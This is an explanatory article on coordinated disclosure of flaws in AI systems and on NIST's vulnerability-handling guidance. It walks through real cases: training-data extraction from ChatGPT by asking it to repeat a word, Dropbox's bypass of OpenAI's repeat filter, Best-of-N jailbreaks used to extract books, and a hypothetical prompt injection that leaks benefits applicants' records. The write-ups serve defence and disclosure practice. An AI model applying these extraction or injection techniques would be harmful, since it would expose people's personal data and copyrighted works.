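# Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities found by testing AI systems, and the NIST guidance on handling reports

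## Coordinated disclosure and what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a flaw in a computer system to those who can fix it, then publishing it later on an agreed or announced schedule. It comes from software security, where outsiders often find flaws in products, and researchers who test AI systems have adopted it with few changes. The *reporter* is the person or organization that reports the flaw. The *developer*, usually called the vendor in software security, makes or runs the affected AI system. The *embargo* is the period when both keep the flaw from the public so that the developer can fix it. Sometimes a third party, the *coordinator*, passes reports between them and helps schedule publication.

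In a well-documented early case in AI, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to recite text it had memorised from its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, but by 2023 alignment, the further training that makes chat models behave as helpful assistants, seemed to have stopped ChatGPT from reciting it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* describes how the team asked the model to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It did so for a while, then drifted into unrelated text, some of which came word for word from its training data. The team confirmed this by searching nine terabytes of public web text for exact matches at least 50 tokens long (about 38 words; tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). Queries costing $200 produced more than 10,000 matches.

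According to the team's companion post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. The team did not understand it until 31 July, when they found long stretches of the output in a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August, discussed the details with the company, waited 90 days and published on 28 November. They disclosed nearly everything, including the prompt, a transcript and 100 of the longest passages they had recovered.

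### Silence, publication, or a head start for the developer

The team could have kept quiet, which would have given attackers no help but protected users only until someone else found the flaw. In early August 2023, before OpenAI had heard about it, several other people independently found the same repeated-word behaviour, and at least one of them posted about it on Twitter. Luckily, they did not realise that the model was outputting training data. Silence can also leave a flaw unfixed, because a developer cannot repair a flaw it does not know about. Even a developer that has been told can put off the repair indefinitely if it knows that the reporter will never publish.

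In a milder form, the finder tells the developer privately and the developer tells its customers. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, guidance from a long-established coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, some finders accept this if the developer can reach every known customer, though for widely used products it often cannot. ChatGPT, for example, had about a hundred million weekly users at the time.

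Immediate publication, or *full disclosure*, is easier to defend than its reputation suggests. Its supporters argue, according to CERT/CC's summary, that users can protect themselves, make informed choices about products and demand action from the vendor, while other researchers can check the finding. It also puts the most pressure on the developer. However, attackers learn of the flaw on the same day as the people who have to fix it. How much users gain depends on whether they can act on the information. A company that had built a product on ChatGPT could have blocked repeated words in its own software. The risk fell on people whose phone numbers were in the training data, and they could have done nothing to reduce it.

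Coordinated disclosure is meant to press the developer to fix a flaw without alerting attackers to it early. The developer learns of the flaw before the public does, and knows that it will be published on a certain date whether or not a fix exists. The drawback is that users go on using a flawed system without knowing it until the embargo ends. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* distinguishes two versions. In "responsible" disclosure, the reporter announces a timeline and expects the vendor to adapt, whereas in coordinated disclosure in the strict sense, the two sides negotiate one. In practice, people use "coordinated" for both. Nasr and colleagues were closer to "responsible" disclosure. They took their 90 days from what they called standard timelines, citing the policy of Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers. A reporter can also choose *limited disclosure*,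 which means describing the problem publicly but withholding working attack code to give a fix time to spread.

The head start helped in the ChatGPT case. When reporters at 404 Media tried the attack after publication, the system refused the request. CPO Magazine noted at the time that OpenAI had made no public statement, so outsiders had to try the attack themselves to judge the fix.

### How coordination became the norm

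Software security reached this compromise over some thirty years, starting with the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that someone released from a computer at MIT on 2 November 1988. Within hours it had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the internet, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. No single organisation was responsible for collecting reports or distributing fixes. According to Communications of the ACM, two officials at DARPA, the US military research agency that had funded much of the network, recommended a permanent team, and the agency set one up on 14 November. DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team a month later, with its coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh.

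That centre, CERT/CC, began by responding to attacks on research networks and became the best-known coordinator in the field. It takes in reports, brings the affected parties together and helps them agree on a date. Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) set out its methods in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. They start from the premise that vendors supply the fixes but are not the only ones who find flaws, so someone has to coordinate between finders and vendors. CyberScoop treated the guide as a late arrival because the US Justice Department and a process run by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had already issued guidance. The advice is still current. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Japan and the Netherlands published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure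 Program to Work With Security Researchers*.

Two international standards formalise coordinated disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how an organisation coordinates reports with outside parties and issues *advisories*, the notices that tell those affected what a flaw is and what to do about it. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the organisation handles reports internally. In 2020 the US Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for federal agencies in line with both standards. *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (Schaffer, Mell and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for government systems based on them.

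That document's distinction between mitigation and remediation matters a good deal for AI. A *mitigation* temporarily reduces a flaw's impact or the chance that someone exploits it, while a *remediation* eliminates or neutralises the flaw. Schaffer and colleagues advise agencies that have only a mitigation to label it as such in the advisory, and to issue another advisory when they have a remediation.

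### What counts as a vulnerability

Coordinated disclosure assumes that people can recognize a vulnerability. The usual definition comes from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the shared list that gives each publicly disclosed software vulnerability an identifier. It defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality (by reading what should stay secret), integrity (by altering what should stay fixed) or availability (by putting the system out of action). The ChatGPT flaw fits under confidentiality, though somewhat awkwardly, because the team could only verify passages that were already on the public web. Still, the output included real people's contact details. The later conference version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports phone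 numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs in which the model had stopped performing its task.

A vulnerability is a potential for harm, while an *incident* is an event in which harm has occurred, such as the Morris worm. If a stalker had used the repeated-word prompt to get somebody's home number, that would also have been an incident.

*Red-teaming* means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, but with permission or in good faith, as Nasr and colleagues did with ChatGPT. Among other things, red-teamers look for *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A simple jailbreak called Best-of-N resubmits a refused request with random changes to spelling, capitals and word order until the model complies with one version. For example, it might change "continue the story verbatim" to "C0ntinuE th3 st0ry verb@tim".

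A *prompt injection* is an attack placed in material that an AI system reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden line telling the assistant to send the user's files to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the injection has worked. Some engineers use the term more broadly, for any crafted input that an application pastes into its prompt. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) describe a case of that kind in *Bye Bye Bye*. In April 2023, their colleagues at the file-storage company Dropbox found that long runs of repeated characters, typed into the user-controlled part of a prompt, made OpenAI's models disregard the instructions around them. This was an early instance of the weakness that Nasr found by accident three months later.

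Many complaints about AI systems fit none of these categories. A *behavioural flaw* is an undesirable pattern of model behaviour that is not a security vulnerability, such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a model that an independent auditor has certified as unbiased but that turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. No one has broken into the system, but the developer, the auditor and the people in that group all need to know about the bias. The paper proposes a parallel disclosure process for such cases, with a broader notion of "flaw" that includes any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope.

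Even security problems in AI systems have not fit neatly into the CVE system. Cattell and colleagues counted two CVE entries for machine-learning systems when they wrote. One concerned a mail filter that leaked enough information for an attacker to build a copy of it. A security firm also found a way past Cylance's malware detector. CERT issued a public note about it, but the flaw never received a CVE identifier.

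### Where AI findings depart from software bugs

A conventional bug usually gives the same result each time, so a developer can reproduce it by following the reporter's steps. A language model's output varies from one run to the next, and small changes to the input greatly affect it. When Nasr and colleagues tried different words in the repetition attack, "company" drew out training data more than 164 times as often as "know". A developer that tested the report with a word that rarely worked might have dismissed it. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is nearly worthless, but a method that reliably gets messages past it is useful. A report about a model therefore needs to state how often the problem occurred and in how many attempts. It also needs a date, because developers change hosted models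 without telling users which version they are getting, and after a change nobody outside the developer can reproduce the original result.

The harder problem is knowing when a flaw is gone. Nasr and his co-authors anticipated this in their companion post, where they distinguish a vulnerability from an exploit, the particular attack that takes advantage of it. In their example, a program that pastes whatever a user types into a database command is vulnerable, and a user name containing "drop table", a command that deletes data, exploits it. A firewall that discards any message containing "drop table" stops that attack but leaves the program vulnerable. With ChatGPT, the exploit was the request to repeat a word. The vulnerabilities were that the model had memorised a lot of text and that a user could make it *diverge* from its normal behaviour. A filter for repeated words would stop only the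 exploit, so in NIST's terms it would be a mitigation.

OpenAI put in such a filter around the time the paper came out, and Dropbox's engineers got past it within weeks. The filter blocked single tokens repeated many times, so Breitenbach and Wood's team repeated a two-token string instead. On 8 January 2024 GPT-3.5 responded to one such string with passages from a software manual. The next day GPT-4, which the original paper had not shown to be vulnerable, produced a long extract from the Book of Genesis, though not on every attempt. Dropbox reported this to OpenAI on 24 January, and OpenAI asked for a 90-day embargo and soon confirmed that the findings were vulnerabilities. By 29 January the filter blocked multi-token repeats as well, and OpenAI let Dropbox publish early, on 19 March. The coordination went about as well as one could hope. Breitenbach and Wood call the result a remediation,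 but the change they describe widened the filter and left the memorised text in the models.

A proper repair requires knowing why the model diverges, which was not explained until 2025. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the cause in models whose internals are open to inspection, mainly Meta's LLaMA-2. These models give the first token of any text an outsized share of their attention, which helps them write fluently. An early layer marks the first token, and a particular neuron later in the model amplifies any token that carries the mark. Repetition makes the early layer mark other tokens too. When a fixed opening is followed by *n* copies of one token, the opening's share of the layer's attention shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, because the attention weights always sum to one. The layer's output for the last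 copy therefore approaches its output for the same token standing alone at the start of a text. The model then treats each copy in a long run as if it were a first token, and its output diverges.

Yona and colleagues used this explanation to develop a new attack, which mixes similar tokens without exact repetition and so would pass a filter that looks for repeats. They also used it to develop a correction inside the model that stops both attacks without harming its performance on other tasks. This correction is much closer to remediation than any filter, but it fixes only the divergence.

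The model still contains memorised text, and other attacks can extract it. The 2025 version of Nasr and colleagues' paper describes an attack through fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a developer's model further on their own examples. For $3, the team trained GPT-3.5 to continue whatever text it received, using 1,000 passages that the repeated-word attack had already extracted. Almost 24% of its answers then contained memorised text, up from 0.3%. Filtering repeated words does not stop this attack, and the team expects it to be harder to block without significant changes to the fine-tuning service. The result also gives reporters a reason to be careful about what they publish, since passages extracted in one attack were effective training data for the next.

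Embargoes get more complicated when a technique works on several developers' models. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues believed that ChatGPT was the only commercial model vulnerable to their attack, so they reported it to OpenAI. Google released its Gemini models after the paper came out. When the team tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts but rarely leaked text, and the team traced the text it did leak to only 23 documents.

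*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) involved four developers from the start. In August 2025, the researchers found that they could get commercial models to recite copyrighted books by supplying an opening line and asking for more. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a Best-of-N jailbreak. Without a jailbreak, they recovered 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. It took 5,179 jailbreak attempts to get OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to start reciting, compared with 258 for Claude, and it stopped after one chapter. These results come from the best single run for each model, under settings that differed between models, so they do not rank the four. The researchers recovered far less of most of the other books.

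Ahmed and colleagues told all four companies on 9 September 2025 and announced a 90-day embargo. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, though companies routinely retire old models and the removal may have been unrelated to the report. The method still worked on some of the systems when the embargo ended on 9 December, and Ahmed and colleagues published in January 2026, as the deadline allowed. They held back the long extracts from books in copyright and released full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The case also fits the CVE definition poorly, because the people with most to lose were authors and publishers, who neither run these systems nor count as users in the sense used in advisories.

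Some developers release their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, for anyone to download. Nasr and colleagues sent early drafts to the makers of several such models, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral, but those makers could do less than OpenAI. OpenAI could put a filter in front of ChatGPT in a few days because every request passes through its servers, while a developer that has released weights cannot recall or change the copies. Breitenbach and Wood warn organisations that host their own models to build their own defences. Yona and colleagues have published their code, so an operator can apply the correction to its own copy of LLaMA-2, though an attacker with a copy can leave it out.

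## The NIST guidance on receiving and assessing a report

The *Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020* gave NIST 180 days to write guidelines on how federal agencies should receive reports of security flaws and share information about fixes. NIST published the guidelines almost two and a half years later, in May 2023, as Special Publication 800-216 by Schaffer and colleagues. Despite the Act's name, the guidelines cover every information system that an agency owns or controls, not only internet-connected devices, as well as the contractors who supply those systems. They don't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems agree.

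SP 800-216 is advisory. It uses "should" for a preferred course that an agency need not follow, and organisations outside government may use the document voluntarily. The binding rules are in CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, a September 2020 order that gave executive-branch agencies 180 days to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. Neither document binds AI companies, but SP 800-216 is useful for judging how a developer handles a report, because it is free to read and NIST based its procedure on the two ISO standards, which companies also use. SP 800-216 does not mention AI. A revision may not come soon, since the project's web page, NIST's *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (2021), carries a notice that the project lead has left.

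### Which flaws count

Schaffer and colleagues use "vulnerability" to mean a security vulnerability in an information system, not a weakness in, say, physical security or foreign policy. The Act relies on a more exact definition, now in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), which defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. Security controls are the measures that protect a system and its information against unauthorised efforts to harm their confidentiality, integrity or availability.

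A federal agency might run a public chatbot that answers benefits applicants' questions, reads the documents they upload and looks up the status of their applications. If a document containing hidden instructions can make the chatbot reveal another applicant's data, that is a vulnerability, because the document defeats the controls that keep each record private. If the chatbot instead tells eligible people that they do not qualify, it might hurt more applicants than the leak would. But this is a behavioural flaw, which the guidance does not cover, because nobody has defeated a control.

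Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A safeguard that stops the chatbot from explaining how to forge a payslip is a control in the everyday sense, but it protects the agency's budget and other people, not the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the chatbot. On a strict reading, a jailbreak that only gets past this safeguard falls outside the definition. However, NIST's glossary collects several definitions of "vulnerability" from its other publications, and one of them covers any software error that causes unintended behaviour. That definition would include jailbreaks and probably sycophancy. An organisation that borrows SP 800-216 for an AI system and wants to hear about such flaws would do best to name them in its policy.

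### Who handles a report

The *reporter* can be anyone, including a member of the team that runs the system. The *system owner* is the person or organisation responsible for the system, which for the chatbot might be the agency's digital services team. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Program Office* (VDPO) takes in reports, helps the owner deal with them and talks to the reporter. Schaffer and colleagues would like it to be part of the IT security office closest to the system. Existing security employees can do the work, so the VDPO does not need its own staff.

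The *Federal Coordination Body* is above the VDPOs and consists of government bodies that each serve a part of the government, such as the military or the civilian agencies. Its members keep databases of reports, route each report to the right office and sometimes give technical help to offices that lack it. A reporter can write to a member or directly to a VDPO, which then sends the member a copy.

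An *external coordinator* is any other body that receives the report. CERT/CC is one example, but Schaffer and colleagues also include the developer of any commercial or open-source software that the agency uses, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "coordinator". If the benefits agency rents its chatbot's model from an AI company, that company counts as an external coordinator. The Coordination Body or the VDPO would forward the report to the company, and the Coordination Body would then follow the company's progress and keep the reporter informed.

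### Before a report arrives

Each VDPO writes an internal policy on handling reports and a public one for reporters. The public policy explains where to send a report, when to expect a reply, which kinds of testing the agency allows and how far a tester may go after finding a flaw. It should also commit the agency not to recommend or pursue legal action against reporters who follow the rules. CISA's binding version also protects researchers who break a rule by accident, as long as the agency judges their research to be a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Agencies must also accept anonymous reports, and they may not restrict testing to researchers they have vetted or to US citizens.

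An agency's disclosure policy may not cover the AI models it rents. An agency cannot authorise tests on a supplier's systems, and CISA tells agencies to leave a supplier's service out of the policy if the supplier will not allow testing. A researcher might therefore have permission to test the benefits chatbot's web page and document reader but not the model behind them, although a single uploaded file involves all three. CISA suggests that agencies decide what to include by asking who would have to fix a flaw in each part, and that they tell researchers clearly which parts they may test.

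Reports can come in by web form, email or telephone. CISA prefers web forms because they protect a report in transit and can require the important details. It also says that reporting a flaw to an agency should be easier than tweeting about it. Schaffer and colleagues recommend a secure channel, with access to the technical details and the reporter's personal information limited to staff who need them. They also ask VDPOs to monitor public sources and customer service channels. This is good advice for a chatbot, since an applicant who sees a stranger's income on the screen is more likely to call the helpline than to look for a security form.

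The VDPO then tells the reporter that the report has arrived, and the Coordination Body records it in a database to track its progress. CISA requires agencies to set target times for acknowledging, assessing and resolving reports, but it lets them choose those times and sets no general deadline for a fix.

### Filling in the report

Schaffer and colleagues list nine items that a report could include. Below, a hypothetical researcher reports the leak in the benefits chatbot. The first time her hidden instruction worked, the chatbot gave her a stranger's name, address and monthly income. She then rewrote the instruction to ask only for an application's reference number, and uploaded the new file forty times.

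| Item | The researcher's entry |
|---|---|
| Product or service, and affected versions | Benefits chatbot on the agency's website. Version unknown. Tested 2–4 March. |
| Host or network interface | Web address of the chat page |
| Type of vulnerability | Prompt injection through an uploaded document |
| Possible root cause | The chatbot obeys text in applicants' files and can open any applicant's record |
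| Proof-of-concept code or other evidence | The PDF, screenshots without the stranger's details, and the time of every session |
| Tools and steps to reproduce | Start a new session, upload the PDF, ask for a summary. 8 of 40 attempts returned a reference number that was not hers. |
| Impact and severity estimate | Exposure of applicants' personal data. High. |
| Scope, and other products thought to be affected | Perhaps other agencies' chatbots from the same supplier. She has not contacted them. |
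| Disclosure plans | Embargo of 90 days from the report, then publication without the PDF |

The agency can see from the last entry how long it has. Schaffer and colleagues set no standard embargo, but they suggest that the Coordination Body work out a schedule with any reporter who plans to publish. According to CISA, many researchers consider it appropriate to publish between 45 and 90 days after first contacting the organisation, and a longer delay starts to look unreasonable. Agencies may ask for a reasonable, limited time to respond, but otherwise they may not try to stop a reporter from telling others about the flaw.

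Several of the items suit ordinary software better than a chatbot. No single version number describes the benefits chatbot, because its behaviour depends on the model, the agency's standing instructions, the software that extracts text from documents and the rules for looking up records. The researcher can therefore only give dates, and the agency may not know when the supplier updates the model. If the agency has kept its logs, it can use the session times to find out which version she tested.

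Her steps reproduce the leak only one time in five, so she has counted her attempts. Each success may expose another person's record, a risk that software testers seldom face. Asking only for reference numbers is a sensible compromise, but it would be better if the agency gave researchers access to the records of a few fictitious applicants.

She can only guess at the root cause. She can see that the chatbot obeyed her document, but from outside she cannot tell whether the model has access to every record or whether some other component fetched the wrong one. She also cannot tell which other services use the same model. Schaffer and colleagues ask reporters to state, where applicable, whether a flaw affects several systems and whether the other owners know about it. If the model is rented, probably only the supplier has that information.

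### Setting a priority

The Coordination Body ranks incoming reports by how easy the flaw seems to exploit, how exposed government systems are to it and how severe the effects would be for users. A VDPO can also make a first ranking. Schaffer and colleagues recommend a documented scoring method and give the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as an example. The score is then adjusted for the government's own exposure and users. The guidance links to a calculator for CVSS version 3.1, but six months after it was published, FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, replaced that version with *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023).

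An analyst using version 4.0 first assigns eleven *base metrics*. Five describe the attack:

- *Attack vector*: can the attacker work from anywhere on the internet, or only from somewhere closer, down to touching the machine?
- *Attack complexity*: does the attacker have to get around defences built into the system?
- *Attack requirements*: does success depend on conditions that the attacker does not fully control?
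- *Privileges required*: what access does the attacker need beforehand?
- *User interaction*: does anyone else have to do something, such as open a file?

The other six rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems affected.

CVSS converts these answers into a score from 0 to 10. Its designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups of similar severity, asked experts to compare the groups, and used the comparisons to rank them. A lookup table gives each group a score. The most severe combination in a group gets that score, and the others get slightly less, depending on how far they fall below it. Scores of 4.0 to 6.9 are rated medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

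Two further sets of metrics can change the score. The *threat* metric records whether attack code is public or attackers are already using the flaw, and the *environmental* metrics describe the organisation in which the system runs. If an analyst leaves them blank, the formula uses the worst-case values. NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which publishes scores for CVE entries, also uses the worst case when facts are missing. According to its *Vulnerability Metrics*, a flaw that a vendor announces without any details gets a 10.0.

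Some of the answers for the benefits chatbot are easy, because an attacker can exploit it over the internet without special access or anyone else's help. The one-in-five success rate is harder to classify. FIRST describes a low-complexity attack as one with "repeatable success", but it also specifies that complexity does not depend on how many attempts an attack takes. It puts attacks that may need several launches under attack requirements, and gives the example of a race condition, where an attack works only if events inside the program happen in a particular order. The randomness in a model's output is similar enough that the analyst should record attack requirements as "present" and leave complexity at "low". The success rate itself does not affect the CVSS score, so an attack that worked once in five hundred attempts would get the same score.

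Confidentiality is the answer that matters most. FIRST reserves "high" for the loss of all the system's information, or of some information whose disclosure has a direct, serious impact. "Low" covers cases where the attacker gets some restricted information but cannot control which. The researcher could not choose whose record came back, which points to "low". On the other hand, the records contain people's addresses and incomes, and an attacker could write a script to upload the file all night and collect whatever came out. With "low" the flaw scores 6.3, which is medium, and with "high" it scores 8.2. The second answer seems right, mainly because of the script. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the answers behind it as well, in a standard shorthand:

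`CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

A reader who disagrees can find "VC:H", the rating for confidentiality, and change it.

The agency still has to consider its own circumstances. Marking confidentiality as highly important to the agency leaves the score at 8.2, because the formula already includes that assumption. The number of people in the database does not affect the score. FIRST lists the number of customers affected among the factors organisations should weigh separately, and NVD warns that CVSS does not measure risk. A benefits database may hold millions of records, so the agency has good reason to put this report near the top of its list.

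CVSS is even less suited to jailbreaks. It counts harm to people only when physical injury from the flaw is predictable, which leaves out much of what makes a jailbreak serious. Jailbreaks now have their own severity scale.

Schaffer and colleagues depart from the ISO standards on one point of scoring. When a flaw affects several government systems, they set its priority by the highest score it gets on any of them, whereas ISO/IEC 30111 recommends the score for the most common configuration. For example, ten agencies might use the same chatbot product. Nine have connected it only to public web pages, where the malicious document can reveal nothing private, but the benefits agency has connected it to applicants' records. The flaw would look trivial under the ISO rule, but under NIST's it scores 8.2 and the Coordination Body treats it as urgent. Schaffer and colleagues accept the ISO rule for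 software products, which may run in many configurations, most of them unknown to the vendor. The government, however, is dealing with systems already in use and can find out how each one is set up. An AI developer is somewhere in between, because it sells a product to many customers but often runs the model itself, so it may know which customers have connected the model to sensitive data.

In June 2026, CISA gave agencies another way to rank flaws. Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (CISA, 2026) requires them to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer low-risk ones. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, whether the attack gives them control of the system, and whether anyone is already using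 it. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four. The chatbot leak meets the first and probably the second, but the attacker does not take control of the system and the agency knows of no attacks, so the three-day limit would not apply. The directive mainly covers installing security updates, and there may be no update that stops a model from following instructions in the wrong text.

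### Checking the report and replying

Before anyone can test the claim, the VDPO must find out whose system it concerns. Schaffer and colleagues treat this as a separate step and warn that it can take several rounds, because reporters often name a service without knowing what software it runs on. Here the agency may control which records the chatbot can open, while the supplier controls how the model responds to instructions in documents. The guidance nevertheless makes a single VDPO responsible for each vulnerability, normally the one closest to the affected system. This rule is useful for AI products because an agency and its supplier could each think the other is responsible for the flaw.

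With the VDPO's support, the system owner then tries to reproduce what the reporter saw. The investigators also look for similar reports, check whether other products have the same flaw and, if they find it, look for the root cause. Their findings can raise or lower the priority.

Failing to reproduce a chatbot flaw is weak evidence that the flaw doesn't exist. If the malicious document works one time in five and each attempt is independent, an analyst who uploads it five times will miss the flaw about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It takes fourteen attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Even fourteen may be too few, because the one-in-five rate is only an estimate from the researcher's eight successes in forty attempts. Her results are also compatible with a true rate of 9%, at which the analyst would need 32 attempts. These figures hold only if the chatbot has not changed since she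 tested it.

A success can also mislead, because language models sometimes invent plausible details, and the reference numbers the researcher saw might belong to nobody. Nasr and colleagues could check ChatGPT's output against public web pages, but this researcher has no access to the benefits database. The agency can compare her screenshots and session logs with the actual records. A match would confirm the leak even if the analysts never repeat it. The agency should also search its logs for other uploads that had the same effect, since CISA requires agencies to assess whether a reported flaw has already done harm.

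Schaffer and colleagues distinguish between finding that no vulnerability exists and failing to verify one. In the first case, whoever first received the report explains the finding to the reporter, who can respond with further evidence and restart the investigation. In the second, the VDPO passes the report to the Coordination Body, which closes it in the database and handles any final communication with the reporter. Negative results for AI systems will nearly always be the second kind, because a limited number of failed attempts cannot show that a model will never do something. A useful reply would therefore state how many times the agency tried to reproduce the flaw, on what dates and with which version of the model. The reporter could then judge whether the flaw was gone or the agency had failed to trigger it by chance. CISA insists on replies because a reporter who hears nothing may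 conclude that the agency will not fix the flaw, and publish it to force a response.

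## The NIST guidance on fixing a flaw and telling the public

Once the benefits agency has confirmed that its chatbot leaks applicants' records, SP 800-216 assigns the repair based on who is responsible for the faulty software. If the government developed or supports it, the Federal Coordination Body sends the report and its own findings to the responsible VDPO, which leads the repair under its internal policy. If a company or an open-source project wrote the software, that developer makes the repair.

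The chatbot has faults in both the agency's code for looking up records and the supplier's model. The VDPO can get the agency's code changed within days, but it has to rely on the supplier to change the model. Schaffer and colleagues advise agencies to cover the handling and correction of vulnerabilities in their contracts. Those terms may be the only real leverage the VDPO has over the supplier.

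The system owner does most of the engineering. The VDPO makes sure it gets done, can lend technical staff if the owner asks, and reports its progress to the Coordination Body. The guidance does not specify how often the VDPO must report or what evidence it must provide, so an entry reading only "resolved" would be enough.

### Mitigation, remediation and testing

Schaffer and colleagues suggest that an owner could start with a short-term mitigation, such as a configuration change, and follow it with a more thorough mitigation or a remediation. The quickest mitigation for the chatbot is to switch off document uploads. This stops the attack within minutes, but applicants then have to send their payslips by post. The supplier could instead keep uploads on and filter hidden text out of the files. But an attacker could then put the instruction in visible text, much as Dropbox's engineers got past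 OpenAI's filter for repeated words.

The fix for the leak is conventional. The agency makes applicants sign in and changes the records system to give the chatbot only the signed-in applicant's record. The model may still follow instructions in a malicious document, but it can no longer fetch anyone else's data.

This leaves the prompt injection unsolved. If an applicant uploads a form that a fraudster prepared, hidden text in it might still make the chatbot give the fraudster's telephone number as the agency's helpline. The agency therefore needs to record the leak and the injection as separate flaws, or readers will differ on what "fixed" means. The guidance accepts a flaw being either "mitigated or remediated", so an agency may stop at mitigation. That is realistic for prompt injection, since the agency cannot retrain the supplier's model.

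After the release, the agency should test and monitor the fix to confirm that it works, doesn't stop the product from doing its job and hasn't introduced new vulnerabilities. A filter is hard to test. If it stops 300 malicious uploads in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), and someone who uploaded a thousand such files might get ten records. The filter also has to let genuine payslips through. The change to the records system is easier to check, because the system either refuses a request for a stranger's record or allows it.

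Monitoring continues until the fix needs no further updates. Monitoring matters more for a chatbot than for most software, because the supplier may replace the model without notice, and a filter that worked with the March version might fail with the May version. The restriction in the records system would still work after the change, since it does not depend on how the model behaves.

Finally, the VDPO should make sure developers learn from the flaw's root cause. In this case, the lesson is that a chatbot should never have access to data its user is not allowed to see. In their July 2026 guide, CISA and its partners also ask suppliers to search their products for other flaws of the same class and to tell senior leadership about classes that keep recurring.

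### Deciding whether to publish

For every verified vulnerability, someone has to decide whether to issue an advisory, who should receive it and which channel to use. Schaffer and colleagues define "the public" as anyone who might be affected by the flaw or need to act on it. That can mean the whole world or only the users of one system, so a notice inside a chatbot could count as telling the public.

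An agency may consider public disclosure if any of five conditions holds:

- The flaw is not publicly known, meaning that it has no CVE identifier.
- People outside government use the system.
- The flaw may have exposed personal or other sensitive information.
- The flaw is in a product and could affect the security of users outside the agency.
- The public is at risk of harm or needs to do something, such as install an update or change a password.

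The chatbot meets at least the first three conditions. However, meeting a condition does not oblige the agency to publish, and Schaffer and colleagues say publication is "likely unnecessary" when staff have already fixed the system and found no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. The chatbot could soon meet both criteria. But they offer this case as an example of a flaw that does not affect the public, and a leak of applicants' incomes does affect the public. The better reading is therefore that the agency should publish, although an owner who preferred to say nothing could cite this passage in support.

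Finding no evidence of exploitation may also mean little. If the agency keeps chat logs for sixty days and the chatbot has been running since the autumn, searching the logs can't show whether anyone exploited the flaw in the first few months.

The guidance is inconsistent about who decides. One passage gives the decision to the VDPO, while another gives it to the system owner, in coordination with the VDPO. The process summary also names the system owner. The difference matters because the owner has more to lose from an embarrassing announcement than the VDPO does. If a flaw affects several government systems, the Coordination Body decides.

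When the flaw is in commercial or open-source software, the Coordination Body works towards a public advisory about that software, for example through the CVE list. It also considers a separate government advisory if the flaw affected the public. A flaw in the chatbot could therefore lead to two notices, one to the supplier's customers about the product and another to applicants about their data.

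Guidance for suppliers is firmer. The 2026 guide from CISA and its partners tells them to avoid *silent fixes*, in which a vendor repairs a flaw without mentioning it. It quotes CERT/CC's reasoning that customers are less likely to install an update if they do not know that it fixes a vulnerability. This reasoning does not apply to a hosted chatbot, which the operator updates for everyone at once, and a silent fix to Microsoft's Copilot has already caused a dispute. There are still good reasons to publish such fixes, because people may want to know that their data was exposed and other organisations may have built the same flaw into their own systems. A footnote makes an exception for government-off-the-shelf software, whose suppliers should disclose flaws non-publicly. A supplier that built a chatbot specially for government might rely on this exception.

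### What goes into an advisory

An agency usually issues an advisory once it has deployed a remediation. If a mitigation comes first, it issues two advisories. If attackers are already using a flaw that has no remediation, an advisory can warn users and explain how to reduce the risk. When several products share a flaw, their owners should coordinate the timing of their advisories.

Schaffer and colleagues suggest that an advisory include:

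- *Identifiers*: the product, the affected versions, how to check which version is running, and a unique label for the flaw, such as a CVE number
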